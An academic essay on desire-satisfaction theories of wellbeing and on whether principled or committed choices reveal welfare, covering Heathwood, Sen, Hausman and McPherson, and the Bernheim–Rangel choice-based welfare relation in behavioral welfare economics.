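Heathwood argues that a fully informed person can prefer the life with less desire satisfaction in it. One might object that whatever drew her to that life would be something she desired, so the life would satisfy that desire. Heathwood first answers with a case of weakness of will, in which people know vividly that they will regret not going to the dentist and still don't go. His second answer involves no weakness of will. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives decadently and likes it, while everyone else is miserable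 and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and wishes she didn't have to, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares whether they do. She can see that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the life of toil.

Some reasons for adding up satisfactions have nothing to do with sacrifice. People change their minds about their lives, so Life Preferentism can imply that the same life is good for someone when she considers it in her twenties and bad for her when she considers it in her fifties. Heathwood thinks the overall value of a life, like its length, can't depend on when we ask. Adding up satisfactions also accounts for ordinary mistakes. A cyclist who doesn't know it is about to rain does what she most wants when she sets off, then spends the ride wishing she had stayed at home.

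He also considers a choice that makes no difference to the rest of the person's life. Alice badly wants to go to a disco with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She knows what she is missing and stays all evening, so it seems that she must want to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco. She therefore appears to get more satisfaction there and to sacrifice nothing.

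Heathwood rejects the last step. How good the disco would have been for Alice depends on the desires she would have had there, not on her desires at the soup kitchen. Say that at the soup kitchen she wants to be there with a strength of 10 and wants to be dancing with a strength of 8. Her evening scores 10 − 8 = 2. If she had gone dancing, she would have wanted to hear that song and dance with that partner, with a combined strength of 15, while her desire to be at the soup kitchen faded to 4. That evening would have scored 15 − 4 = 11. She prefers the soup kitchen throughout her evening there, but it is worse for her by 9 than the disco would have been.

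A critic can change the story so that Alice would have spent the whole disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen. The theory then does imply that the soup kitchen was better for her. Heathwood accepts this, because it is no longer obvious that she loses anything. She would have had a poor night at the disco, and she can deserve admiration for helping people even if doing so was also better for her.

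### Wanting something and finding it attractive

Some sacrifices are harder to explain in this way. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) describes two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One claims to be full and lets the other have it. The friend who gave it up craves the slice all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently, and the rest of her life is unaffected. She seems to have made a small sacrifice, even though she got the outcome she most wanted and went on wanting it.

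Measuring wellbeing by adding up satisfied desires has another awkward result. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone a drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain but leaves her each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy. Each dose satisfies another desire, so on this view her life should keep getting better, which Parfit found implausible.

Heathwood traces both problems to an ambiguity in the word "want". In an example from Justin Gosling, a man is longing for a walk in the country when a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed. The man goes to comfort him with a sinking heart, and later says that he didn't want to go at all. A listener might protest that he must have wanted to, since nobody made him. Both are using the word correctly, but in different senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get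 it, and a person's strongest desire is the one that determines what they choose. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it, finding it appealing and feeling some enthusiasm for it. On Heathwood's later theory, only genuine attraction matters to welfare.

If he is right, Overvold's argument relies on the ambiguity of "want". When "want" covers every motive, including duty, people always do what they most want, but getting what they want in that sense need not be good for them.

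Suppose the slice attracts the generous friend with a strength of 9, and the thought of the other friend eating it attracts her with a strength of 3. If she gives it away she scores 3 − 9 = −6, and if she eats it she scores 9 − 3 = 6, so giving it away leaves her 12 points worse off. Now suppose instead that her values make the slice less tempting, at 5, that her friend's pleasure appeals to her more, at 4, and that if she took the slice she would wish, with a strength of 4, that she hadn't. Giving it away then scores 4 − 5 = −1 and eating it scores 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Heathwood accepts that the selfless choice is better for her in a case like this, so he refuses to exclude moral or altruistic desires as a class. The first case roughly matches what Sen calls commitment and the second what he calls sympathy, though a committed person may also be enthusiastic about her cause.

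The theory also handles Parfit's drug-taker, provided that her morning dose doesn't appeal to her and she simply finds herself taking it. It also implies that a being who pursued goals without enthusiasm would gain nothing by achieving them. Heathwood accepts this and compares such a being to the chess computer Deep Blue.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, finds a similar implication much harder to accept for human beings. People with anhedonia, a loss of interest and pleasure that often accompanies depression, may keep pursuing their aims without enthusiasm. If the condition is mild, it is strange to say that none of their successes does them any good. The same goes for people who are merely exhausted. This is a serious difficulty because such people are common and we think things can go well for them.

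Two other criticisms in the paper are weaker. Mariqueo-Russell observes that a desire can lose its appeal and later regain it, which suggests that there is one kind of desire with two aspects rather than two kinds. Heathwood had already allowed for this, since his theory works equally well if each desire has two strengths, one for its influence on action and one for its appeal. The other criticism concerns a parent who enthusiastically gives her life to save her children from terrible harm. She satisfies a desire of genuine attraction, so the theory seems to imply that she makes no sacrifice. But Heathwood still counts future desires, and by dying she loses everything that would have attracted her later. The criticism therefore applies only to eager sacrifices that leave the rest of a person's life much as it was.

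### Acting on the weaker desire

Mariqueo-Russell would keep a single kind of desire and change the account of motivation. He describes a volunteer who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when she could be lying in the park. The work is important but dull, and while doing it she feels that she is frustrating stronger desires than she is satisfying. Heathwood could say, as he did of Alice, that she would have wanted more and got more in the park. That would explain why handing out leaflets leaves her worse off, but not why she feels, while doing it, that her desire to be in the park is already stronger.

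Her feeling makes sense if desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Suppose her desire to hand out leaflets has a strength of 4 and her desire to be in the park has a strength of 9. She acts on the weaker desire and scores 4 − 9 = −5. We have independent reasons to think that a desire's strength can differ from its power to motivate. Mariqueo-Russell mentions people who want to pay off a credit card but forget and incur a fine, and drivers whose furious urge to shout vanishes as soon as their attention shifts. He also cites the testimony of a severely depressed man who had electroshock therapy hoping it would get him to his son's wedding, but who couldn't get out of bed that day and was heartbroken.

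He grants that some of these cases may have other explanations. His proposal also makes it harder to establish how strong a desire is, since we can no longer infer its strength from what the person does. The proposal is compatible with theories that tie desire to something else, such as the pleasure of imagining that one has what one wants, but an observer would need evidence of that pleasure as well as a record of choices.

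### What the choice of the hospital job would show

Suppose the woman who turned down £60,000 on principle knew exactly what both jobs would be like. If the best life for her is the one she prefers when informed, then the hospital job is better for her, and an economist can count at least £15,000 a year as a benefit to her without asking why she chose it. Of the desire theories discussed here, only this one guarantees that an informed chooser gains, and it also implies that the father lost nothing by dying.

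On the other theories, the job she chose may be worse for her, so an economist would need to know more than what she chose. On Overvold's theory, the economist would need to know what her desire was about, because a desire to do honest work counts towards her welfare but a desire that fewer people smoke does not. Barrett would want to know for whose sake she turned down the tobacco firm. To apply Desire Satisfactionism, we would have to compare her years at the hospital with the years she would have spent at the tobacco firm, including the desires she would have formed only there.

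If only genuine attraction counts, we need to know how much each job appealed to her. Heathwood admits that this makes welfare harder to measure, because choices can "float free" of what attracts people. But he adds that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. Her choice doesn't even show which job she desired more strongly if Mariqueo-Russell is right about motivation. The hospital job would still come first in Hausman's total ranking, but it might satisfy her weaker desire.

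## When a choice is good evidence of the chooser's wellbeing

Philosophers disagree about which desires matter to welfare, and about whether welfare consists in satisfying desires at all. Governments still have to make decisions, such as where to build roads. Many use cost-benefit analysis, in which economists estimate what people would pay for each effect of a policy and treat the total as a measure of benefit. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) looked for a way to defend welfare economics without first deciding what welfare is.

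Hausman and McPherson agree with the critics that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. But preferences can still be evidence of welfare, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. They argue that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests. They call this a partial defence because it applies only when both conditions hold.

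In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) had already granted that choices and desires have some value as evidence of a person's wellbeing, though he complained that reading it from her choices "confounds choosing with benefiting".

### The conditions applied to the two job offers

If the woman took the hospital job because she expected to enjoy the work more, she was concerned with her own interests, and her choice is good evidence of her wellbeing as long as she knew what the job involved. If nobody had told her about the night shifts, her choice might not be good evidence.

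If the harm to smokers would have distressed her, her motive is less clear. She may have been thinking only about the smokers, in which case she doesn't strictly meet the condition of self-interest, even if refusing leaves her better off.

A choice made from commitment does not meet the condition of self-interest. A woman who refuses a job at a tobacco firm on principle may be an excellent judge of her own interests and know exactly how much happier she would be there. More information would have saved Romeo, who thought Juliet was dead, but it wouldn't change this woman's decision, because she isn't basing it on her own interests. The woman whose family taught her that high pay is not for women is more plausibly a poor judge of her own interests. She may be trying to do well for herself but be mistaken about what that would involve.

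How far commitment weakens the evidence depends on how common it is. Suppose 200 people have the same two offers, and 100 of them would be better off at the hospital and 100 at the tobacco firm. If they all choose the job they think is better for them and are right nine times in ten, the hospital gets 90 people who are better off there and 10 who aren't, so the inference from choice to welfare is right for 90% of those who choose it. Now suppose 30 people in each group of 100 refuse tobacco work on principle, while the others choose as before. The hospital gets 30 + 63 = 93 people who are better off there and 30 + 7 = 37 who aren't, so the inference is right for only 93 of the 130, or about 72%.

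The inference that people are better off in the job they choose is still right for 90% of those who take the tobacco job, because nobody takes that job on principle. Among the 60 who refuse it on principle, exactly half are better off at the hospital. If an economist knows that someone refused on principle, that person's choice is no evidence about which job is better for her.

The figure of nine in ten is invented, but Hausman and McPherson need something like it to be true. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that the reliability of self-interested preferences still has to be shown. This would be difficult, because an economist can't find out how often people judge correctly without a measure of welfare that doesn't come from their preferences. If she uses happiness, the result will persuade only those who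 think happiness is what matters, and Hausman and McPherson wanted a defence independent of any theory of welfare. She could restrict the test to goods that nearly every theory recognises, such as health, but those are the cases in which we least need preferences as evidence of what is good for people.

Behavioural economists have also found many choices that don't fit any coherent ranking, which suggests that people's judgement is less steady than the defence requires. Heutel (2024) argues that the evidential defence doesn't justify removing these anomalies before inferring welfare, and that it has implausible implications if economists leave them in.

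### Sorting choices by motive

Even if self-interested preferences were highly reliable evidence of wellbeing, economists would still have to distinguish them from other preferences. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, discusses Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine but didn't want to die, so she made a mistake by her own standards. Hausman thinks economists can sensibly correct preferences that rest on false beliefs, as hers did, or that are not entirely self-interested. But he adds in a footnote that Gertrude might know about the poison and drink it to protect her son. Her behavior would look the same, and an observer who corrected her preference by assuming she hadn't known would get both her motive and her wishes wrong.

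To set aside choices made from commitment, an economist therefore needs separate evidence of people's motives. Defining commitment by its effects would make these choices harder to identify. Sen defines it this way in his 1985 lectures, where an act is committed if the person does it even though it doesn't benefit her on balance, and he notes that this differs from his usage in *Rational Fools*. Under the later definition, economists could identify committed choices only if they already knew how each choice affected the chooser's welfare, which is what they hoped to learn from the choices. They can at least investigate motives separately.

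The kind of choice is only a rough guide to whether it is good evidence of the chooser's wellbeing. What people buy for lunch may be better evidence than what they give to charity. Sen mentions donations to Oxfam for famine relief as payments that may bring the donor no benefit, direct or indirect. But some shoppers pay extra for free-range eggs because they think battery farming is wrong, and some donors give to get invited to the gala. Jobs are especially hard to classify. Most people probably think mainly about pay and conditions, but Schneider and colleagues found higher wages in industries that people consider immoral, which suggests that many also have scruples.

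Economists can also ask people for their reasons. The woman knows more about why she refused the tobacco job than anyone watching her. But a person who refused because she disliked the tobacco firm's manager may say that she had moral objections, and one who refused on principle may tell cynical friends that the hospital was closer to home. Some people don't know their reasons and make them up later. Hausman expects this of employees who stay out of a pension plan only because staying out was the default.

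A better test is to see what the woman does when tobacco isn't involved. The biscuit company, where the daily tasks are the same as at the tobacco firm, could vary its salary until she finds its offer as attractive as the hospital's £45,000. If that happens at £43,000, doing the biscuit work instead of the hospital work is worth £2,000 a year to her. If the tobacco work would be just as pleasant as the biscuit work, she loses that £2,000 plus £15,000 in pay by choosing the hospital, which leaves her £17,000 a year worse off.

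The test is weak because it assumes that the tobacco work would be equally pleasant. The biscuit offer removes her moral objection, but it also removes any distress she would feel about working for a tobacco firm, and that distress would make her worse off. If it would be as bad for her as losing £12,000 a year, she is only £5,000 worse off at the hospital, and if it would be as bad as losing £20,000, she is £3,000 better off there. The test also fails if she has another principle. For example, she may turn down £50,000 from the biscuit company because she thinks she ought to look after the sick, and the economist will then conclude that she enjoys hospital work more than she does. He has to know what her principles are to find a comparison that leaves them out.

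An economist who knows a person's motives may still be unable to classify her choice as self-interested or principled, because she can act from both motives at once. Cudd quotes Sen's observation that group loyalty mixes selfish and selfless behaviour, in both trade unions and families. A union member may go on strike because she wants a pay rise and because she thinks it wrong to let her colleagues strike alone. If an economist excludes her choice when estimating her welfare, he loses evidence of how much the pay rise would benefit her, but including it risks counting her loyalty as a benefit too.

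An economist might try to work out what someone would have chosen if she had cared only about herself. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a similar procedure in behavioural economics, which treats a person's inconsistent choices as errors by a rational agent inside her. Hausman accepts this criticism for preferences that people make up as they choose, but not for preferences that are merely unselfish. His view seems right for someone who can say straight away that she would have taken a tobacco firm's money if the firm had sold anything else. But a nun who has lived in a convent since she was eighteen may have no idea what career she would have chosen without her faith, and an economist would have to invent the answer.

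### Wellbeing and agency

A choice can be poor evidence of what is good for the chooser but good evidence of what she is trying to do. Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* treats agency and wellbeing as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other. This distinction lets us judge how well off she is separately from her success in whatever she has reason to pursue.

In his Tanner Lectures, published as *The Standard of Living*, Sen adds a third, narrower idea. A person's standard of living covers only the part of her wellbeing that comes from the life she herself leads. Misery at a friend's misfortune reduces her wellbeing but not her standard of living. So if the woman refused the tobacco job because she couldn't bear what smoking does to other people, she may have raised her wellbeing while lowering her standard of living.

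The distinction between wellbeing and agency gives us a reason to respect a choice that isn't best for the chooser. Cudd quotes Sen's description of agency as "the moral power to have a conception of the good". If only wellbeing mattered, we would have to either treat her principled refusal as a mistake or insist that it benefited her. On Sen's view, we can accept that it cost her £17,000 a year and still think the decision was hers to make.

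However, we can't infer her success as an agent from her choice alone. If she turned the job down so that fewer people would smoke, and the firm hired someone just as capable the next day, she gave up the money and failed in her aim. If her aim was to have no part in selling tobacco, she achieved it by turning the job down.

Giri argues that separating agency from wellbeing is an unhelpful dualism and that Sen neglects how people develop themselves. People do grow into their principles, and after ten years at the hospital the woman might find the tobacco firm unbearable. But when she first has to choose, the job that fits her principle may not be the one that is better for her wellbeing. Sen also accepts that agency and wellbeing are connected, since people who fail at what they set out to do are likely to feel disappointed and frustrated, which lowers their wellbeing. But people rarely fight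 for a cause in order to avoid disappointment, so the strength of someone's commitment is a poor measure of how much failure would hurt her.

A more serious objection is that people's goals adapt to deprivation just as their desires do. *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* raises this objection to measuring disadvantage by whether people achieve their agency goals. It uses survey data on what a cohort of young people in Britain hoped to do in education and work. A teenager who aims low because she expects little may achieve all her goals. Sen could reply that agency concerns what a person has reason to pursue, which may be more than she actually pursues. But then somebody has to assess her reasons, and it is less clear that we are simply respecting her choice.

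### Overriding a choice for the chooser's own good

Equating choice with welfare is appealing partly because economists then don't have to tell anyone how to live. In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, Hausman (2022) explains that identifying wellbeing with satisfied preferences let economists leave it to individuals to determine what makes them better or worse off. Thoma (2020) describes the underlying ideal as deference to a person's subjective interests. Orthodox economists take these interests to be her preferences, and they show some humility about what others want by inferring those preferences from choices. They might therefore suspect that anyone who says the hospital job is worse for the woman wants to make the decision for her.

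Sen argues that the charge of paternalism applies only when we reject a person's own evaluation of her life, which can differ from what she desires or chooses. The woman who refused on principle may say that she would have been better off at the tobacco firm. If she does, an economist who records the £15,000 as a benefit to her contradicts her, and one who records it as a loss agrees with her. But if the woman whose family taught her to avoid high pay says that she is better off without it, we can disagree only by rejecting her evaluation or by arguing that she would change it if she thought about it without fear.

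Judging that a committed choice makes the chooser worse off is therefore not paternalistic in itself, but preventing the choice for the chooser's own good would be. The usual excuse, that the person would have agreed if she had known the facts, also wouldn't apply to a choice made knowingly. If Gertrude doesn't know about the poison, someone who knocks the cup out of her hand is helping her to get what she wants. If she knows and is protecting Hamlet, knocking it away defeats her purpose. There may be other grounds for stopping her, such as the effect of her death on other people, but those aren't paternalistic.

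Milder interference is harder to assess. Hausman defends policies such as enrolling employees in a pension plan by default, or putting the fruit in front of the chocolate mousse in a cafeteria. Policymakers can't know what is best for each person, but he thinks they can rely on generalisations about what is good for most people, provided that the benefit is almost uncontested and anyone can easily choose otherwise. A job centre might reason in the same way and list its vacancies by salary, with the tobacco firm at the top. Someone firmly opposed to tobacco would scroll past it, but someone equally opposed who had less time might apply for the first job on the list and realise only after a month what she was helping to sell. She might well be better off in that job, so a centre that looked only at her wellbeing would count the list as a success.

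## What behavioral welfare economics can infer from choices

Standard welfare economics needs people to choose consistently, and often they don't. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see why owning the mug first should more than double its value. It is also hard to say which figure is right.

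Behavioral welfare economics tries to work out what we can still learn about welfare from such choices. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed one of its main methods, which is designed for people who choose inconsistently. The method can misjudge the welfare of principled people because they often choose very consistently.

### Ranking options by what people never choose

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) describes each choice by a menu, X, and an ancillary condition, d. The menu contains the options a person can have, as far as she knows. The ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what she picks but that a policymaker wouldn't treat as relevant to her welfare, such as when she chooses, how the options are presented, or which option is the default.

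We can separate the option from the ancillary conditions of a choice by asking what would change if a policymaker chose on the person's behalf. If he has to give her a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would pick, because a red car is the same whoever picks it. But if she would have chosen on a Friday, that fact no longer applies once he chooses for her. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore treat the colour as part of the option and the day of her choice as an ancillary condition, though they accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

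The analyst finds out what she would pick from each menu under each condition, and may drop some choices as unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation, P*, on the choices that remain:

x P* y if she never chooses y when x is available.

If x P* y, the policymaker can treat x as better for her. If she sometimes picks x over y and sometimes y over x, neither ranks above the other, and the policymaker has to accept the ambiguity. In an example of Bernheim's, the least a man would accept for two football tickets varies between $50 and $60 depending on how he is asked. Using the tickets is then worth between $50 and $60 to him, and his choices don't narrow that range further.

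A welfare ranking would be useless if it were circular, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. P* is never circular, provided that the remaining choices cover every finite menu under at least one condition and that she always picks something. Suppose P* did contain this circle and she had to choose from x, y and z. She couldn't pick y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. She would pick nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. The same argument rules out longer circles.

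P* need not be transitive, however. Suppose she picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a when all three are available. Then a P* b and b P* c, but a and c are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. No ordinary utility function fits these choices, but a policymaker can still say that replacing c with b, or b with a, would be an improvement.

In the remaining situations, P* also never implies that she chose badly. If she picks y from a menu, P* ranks nothing else on that menu above y. A relation that ranks no option above any other would also have this property, but P* ranks as many pairs as possible without losing it. If another relation ranks x above y and P* does not, then she chose y on some occasion when x was available, and the other relation implies that this choice was bad.

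### Two people who give to charity

Suppose a firm pays each employee a £100 bonus and asks whether they want to keep it or send it to a famine charity. Some employees fill in the form in front of their colleagues and others do it alone at home. On some forms the box for keeping the money is already ticked, and on others the box for giving it away. Ruth would give under all four conditions because she thinks people with plenty to eat owe something to people without. Tom would give if his colleagues were watching and keep the money if they weren't, whichever box was ticked.

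Ruth never keeps the money when she could give it away, so giving P* keeping, and the method ranks her as better off giving. If she loves to give, that may be correct. But if she gives only from duty and would have been happier spending the £100 on a weekend away, the method counts her sacrifice as a benefit. It does the same for the woman who refuses tobacco work on principle, provided she takes the hospital job however the two firms present their offers. The analyst will find the least ambiguity in the choices of the most committed people, since a less steadfast donor, who gave only when the giving box was already ticked, would get no ranking.

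Tom has chosen each option when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other, and a policymaker can't tell from his choices whether he would be better off with £100 or with a donation in his name. That seems right, because Tom may show what he really wants when he is alone, or his colleagues may remind him of something he cares about. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar dispute about people who choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, and conclude that patterns of choice alone can't resolve it.

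Alternatively, if keeping the money in front of his colleagues would embarrass Tom, being watched affects his welfare and isn't merely an ancillary condition. There are then four possible outcomes, since he can give or keep the money, either watched or alone. His choices are now consistent, because preferring to give when watched doesn't contradict preferring to keep the money when alone. But he never chooses whether to be watched, so we can't tell from his choices whether he would be better off if the firm let everyone fill in the form at home.

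### Why a commitment is not a mistake

Since analysts can drop mistaken choices, they might hope to drop Ruth's. To do so, they need a definition of a mistake that doesn't assume they already know what is good for her. In 2016, Bernheim proposed that a person makes a mistake if she misunderstands her options or their consequences, given the information she has, and would choose differently if she understood them. An American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus clearly makes this kind of mistake.

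Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. Bernheim imagines a woman who picks a yellow box, finds pears in it and says she would have been happier with the apples in the red one. She may have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears and was expecting bananas, we know that she misunderstood her options.

Economists can test for misunderstanding. Bernheim describes a study in which he and two colleagues asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments. For example, one investment might be $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and the other a promise of $24 in 15 days (10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24). If someone would pay less for the first and also fails a test on compound interest, an analyst has grounds for dropping her valuation of the first and keeping that of the second. The difference in price alone wouldn't justify this, since the two descriptions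 might lead her to weigh things differently.

Ruth would pass any test of this kind. Like the woman who refused the tobacco job on principle, she knows what she is giving up, and more information wouldn't persuade her to keep the money.

People can make mistakes when they act on principle. If Ruth's charity spends most of its money on fundraising and she has overlooked the figures it sent her, she may be giving to the wrong charity. An analyst could exclude that choice and work out where she would have sent the money if she had read the figures. The analyst would then learn how she could better serve her principle, but nothing more about whether giving is good for *her*.

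### What P* is supposed to measure

In 2008, Bernheim and Rangel defined welfare directly in terms of choice. They suggested that choices are a proper guide for policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". On this view, Ruth does have higher welfare when she gives, but only because "welfare" no longer means how well her life goes for her.

Bernheim's 2016 paper instead bases P* on people's judgements about their own wellbeing. He distinguishes direct judgements, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect ones, about what will lead to those things. If a woman prefers apples to pears for their own sake, that preference is a direct judgement, and her choice of a box to get apples is an indirect one. Bernheim would defer to her direct judgements, and to her indirect judgements if she is correctly informed.

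Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete ranking of their options in mind. A person can be worried about money, enjoying a glass of wine and itching from a mosquito bite without having any overall sense of wellbeing. She weighs these only when she has to choose or answer a question, and she may weigh them differently each time, so her choices can be inconsistent without any of them being a mistake. Bernheim then proves that P* is the only relation that has no cycles, ranks x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, and never ranks an option above one she chose when both were available.

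This connects P* to wellbeing only if Bernheim is right that choosers seek to benefit themselves, but Ruth doesn't choose that way. His account therefore uses "better off" in roughly its ordinary sense, but may imply something false about Ruth. Bernheim could reply that relying on choices has the advantage of letting each person apply her own conception of what is good, and Ruth's includes feeding the hungry. But then P* measures how well things go by her values, which is closer to what Sen calls agency than to wellbeing.

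### The inner rational agent

The economist Robert Sugden, a longtime critic of this field, objects to the idea that people would have consistent preferences if they reasoned better. He and two co-authors imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is prominently displayed. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the cake's position would still affect his choice.

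Sugden thinks seeing the cake might well make a difference to what SuperReasoner chooses, as Thoma (2020) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Seeing the cake draws Joe's attention to how good it would taste, and the feelings this arouses are not errors of reasoning, so SuperReasoner can have them too. Sugden therefore rejects the picture of a rational agent inside Joe with consistent preferences.

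Sugden extends the criticism to Bernheim and Rangel, because P* ranks two options only when the remaining choices between them don't depend on context. He asks why people's welfare shouldn't vary with context if their choices do. He proposes to stop ranking options by how good they are for a person, and instead to say that she gains whenever she has a larger set of options.

Thoma argues that P* withstands this objection if welfare depends on people's more basic desires about the features of their options, such as taste, health and cost. Joe's desires may be too vague to determine whether cake or fruit is better for him. When he picks cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, he weighs the same desires in two permissible ways, and neither choice is a mistake. If he always picks fruit over crisps, that suggests fruit serves his desires better however he weighs them. This explains why P* relies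 on choices that don't vary with context, and it doesn't require a rational agent inside Joe.

Thoma still worries about dropping mistaken choices, because this overrides people's views about how to achieve their ends. If we defer to people about what to aim for even when they may be wrong, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also defer to them about the means.

Her defence works well for Joe's lunch but doesn't settle Ruth's case, because one of Ruth's basic desires is to do her duty to the hungry. Ruth's choices may show that giving serves her desires better than keeping the money, but this makes her better off only if that desire counts towards her welfare, and Overvold and his successors disagree about whether it does.

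Other philosophers have tried to defend "preference purification", which means working out what people would prefer if they made no errors. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* argues that we can make sense of purification by appealing to structural rationality, roughly coherence among a person's attitudes, without supposing she has a flawless reasoner inside her. The dispute with Hausman also narrowed when Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

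### Basing welfare on what people value

DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, suggests looking at people's values instead of single choices. Suppose Joe is committed to his health: he cares about it, thinks on reflection that he has good reason to, and keeps caring about it across situations. His "values-based preferences" are the ones he expresses by following a plan that fits this commitment. The plan can include some cake. If he eats fruit at 99 lunches out of 100, he is still eating healthily, so choosing cake once doesn't show that he has stopped valuing his health.

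This gives DesRoches a way to identify mistakes. Suppose Joe has 100 lunches, and at each one he wants cake that day and fruit on every other day. If he always acts on what he wants at the time, he eats cake 100 times. But whenever he thinks about it, even with the cake in front of him, he would rather have fruit at all 100 lunches than cake at all 100. So he does worse by his own standards if he always gives in. DesRoches allows an exception for a temptation so strong that Joe would be willing to give in every time he felt one like it.

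"Commitment" is broader here than in Sen's work, because it includes Joe's concern for his own health. DesRoches claims only that satisfying preferences based on such self-regarding values is evidence of wellbeing, and says that some value commitments may have no bearing on it. Ruth's commitment to famine relief may be as stable and well considered as Joe's commitment to his health. Ruth could follow values that don't concern her own good just as faithfully as those that do, so an analyst would have to know which are which before using the proposal.

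### The non-comparability problem

All these approaches compare an option a person chooses with the same option when a policymaker assigns it to her. But choosing can itself make people feel guilty, proud or anxious. If it does, choices can't show how an outcome would affect someone who didn't choose it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky call this the non-comparability problem in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024).

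The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin describe a case in which Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always shares equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish at heart and fervently wishes that someone else would make the decision and give her everything.

The proof that her choices can't reveal this wish is short. Let U(X, x) be a person's welfare when she faces menu X and picks x. If she picks x* from X, we learn only that

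U(X, x*) ≥ U(X, x) for every x in X.

Now take any function W that depends only on the menu, and define

V(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X).

For a given menu X, W(X) does not depend on what she picks. Adding it to both sides of the inequality preserves the ordering, so V(X, x*) ≥ V(X, x), and V explains all her choices exactly as well as U does.

But whether a change of menu helps her can depend on whether U or V measures her welfare. Suppose a policy replaces menu A, from which she picks a, with menu B, from which she picks b. Under U, she gains U(B, b) − U(A, a). Under V, she gains that amount plus W(B) − W(A). Since W can be any function, her gain under V could be any size, positive or negative.

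Suppose the sum is £10. Norma's welfare equals the pounds she receives, minus 8 for guilt if she keeps everything when she could have shared. Nora is identical except that she hates ending up with everything even when she had no choice. In the proof, W is then −7 for the menu whose only option is taking everything, and 0 for every other menu.

| Outcome | Norma's welfare | Nora's welfare |
|---|---|---|
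| Shares when she could have kept everything | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps everything when she could have shared | 2 | 2 |
| Someone else assigns her half | 5 | 5 |
| Someone else assigns her everything | 10 | 3 |

Both women share whenever they have the choice, so for both of them sharing P* keeping everything. A policymaker who relied on P* would assign each of them half. That is right for Nora, but Norma would be better off by 5 with the whole sum.

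Once Norma has to choose, she sacrifices nothing by sharing, which gives her 5 instead of 2. But even though she picks the best option on her menu, we can't infer from her choice how she would fare if an outcome were assigned to her. Ruth, by contrast, may pick an option that is worse for her than another on the same menu.

Nor does the problem arise from inconsistency. In an earlier paper, Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers someone whose wellbeing is

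f(x) − α[g_max − g(x)],

where f(x) is how good the option is for her apart from guilt, g(x) is how virtuous it is, g_max is the virtue of the most virtuous option on the menu, and α is the strength of her guilt. If α is large enough, she always picks the most virtuous option. The bracket is then zero, she feels no guilt, and her wellbeing is f(x). Her choices are perfectly consistent, but they reveal only g, which makes no difference to how well off she ends up. They reveal nothing about f, which makes all the difference.

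Letting Norma choose whether to make the decision doesn't solve the problem. If we offered to hand the decision to someone who would certainly give her everything, she would still feel responsible, because she could have shared. Handing over the decision would be worth 2 to her, and she would decline and share. An observer might conclude that taking away her chance to share would harm her, even though she longs for someone to do it.

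Economists who study such choices often assume that the feelings weaken or disappear when someone is choosing whether to face a decision rather than making it. If she is indifferent between taking $2 and facing a decision that will leave her with $3, they infer that having to decide is as bad for her as losing $1. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this assumption can't be tested by observing choices. In their model, a person may choose a cuisine, then a restaurant and then a dish, and any stage with more than one option can arouse its own feelings. Suppose an analyst changes his estimate of how good a dish would be for her if someone simply assigned it to her. However many stages there are, he can offset the change by adjusting the feelings he attributes to her when she chooses, so that his model predicts the same choices as before.

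The problem also affects policies that restrict what people can do. A woman who chooses to lock her savings away until she retires is exercising her autonomy, so her choice doesn't show how she would feel if the government locked them away for her.

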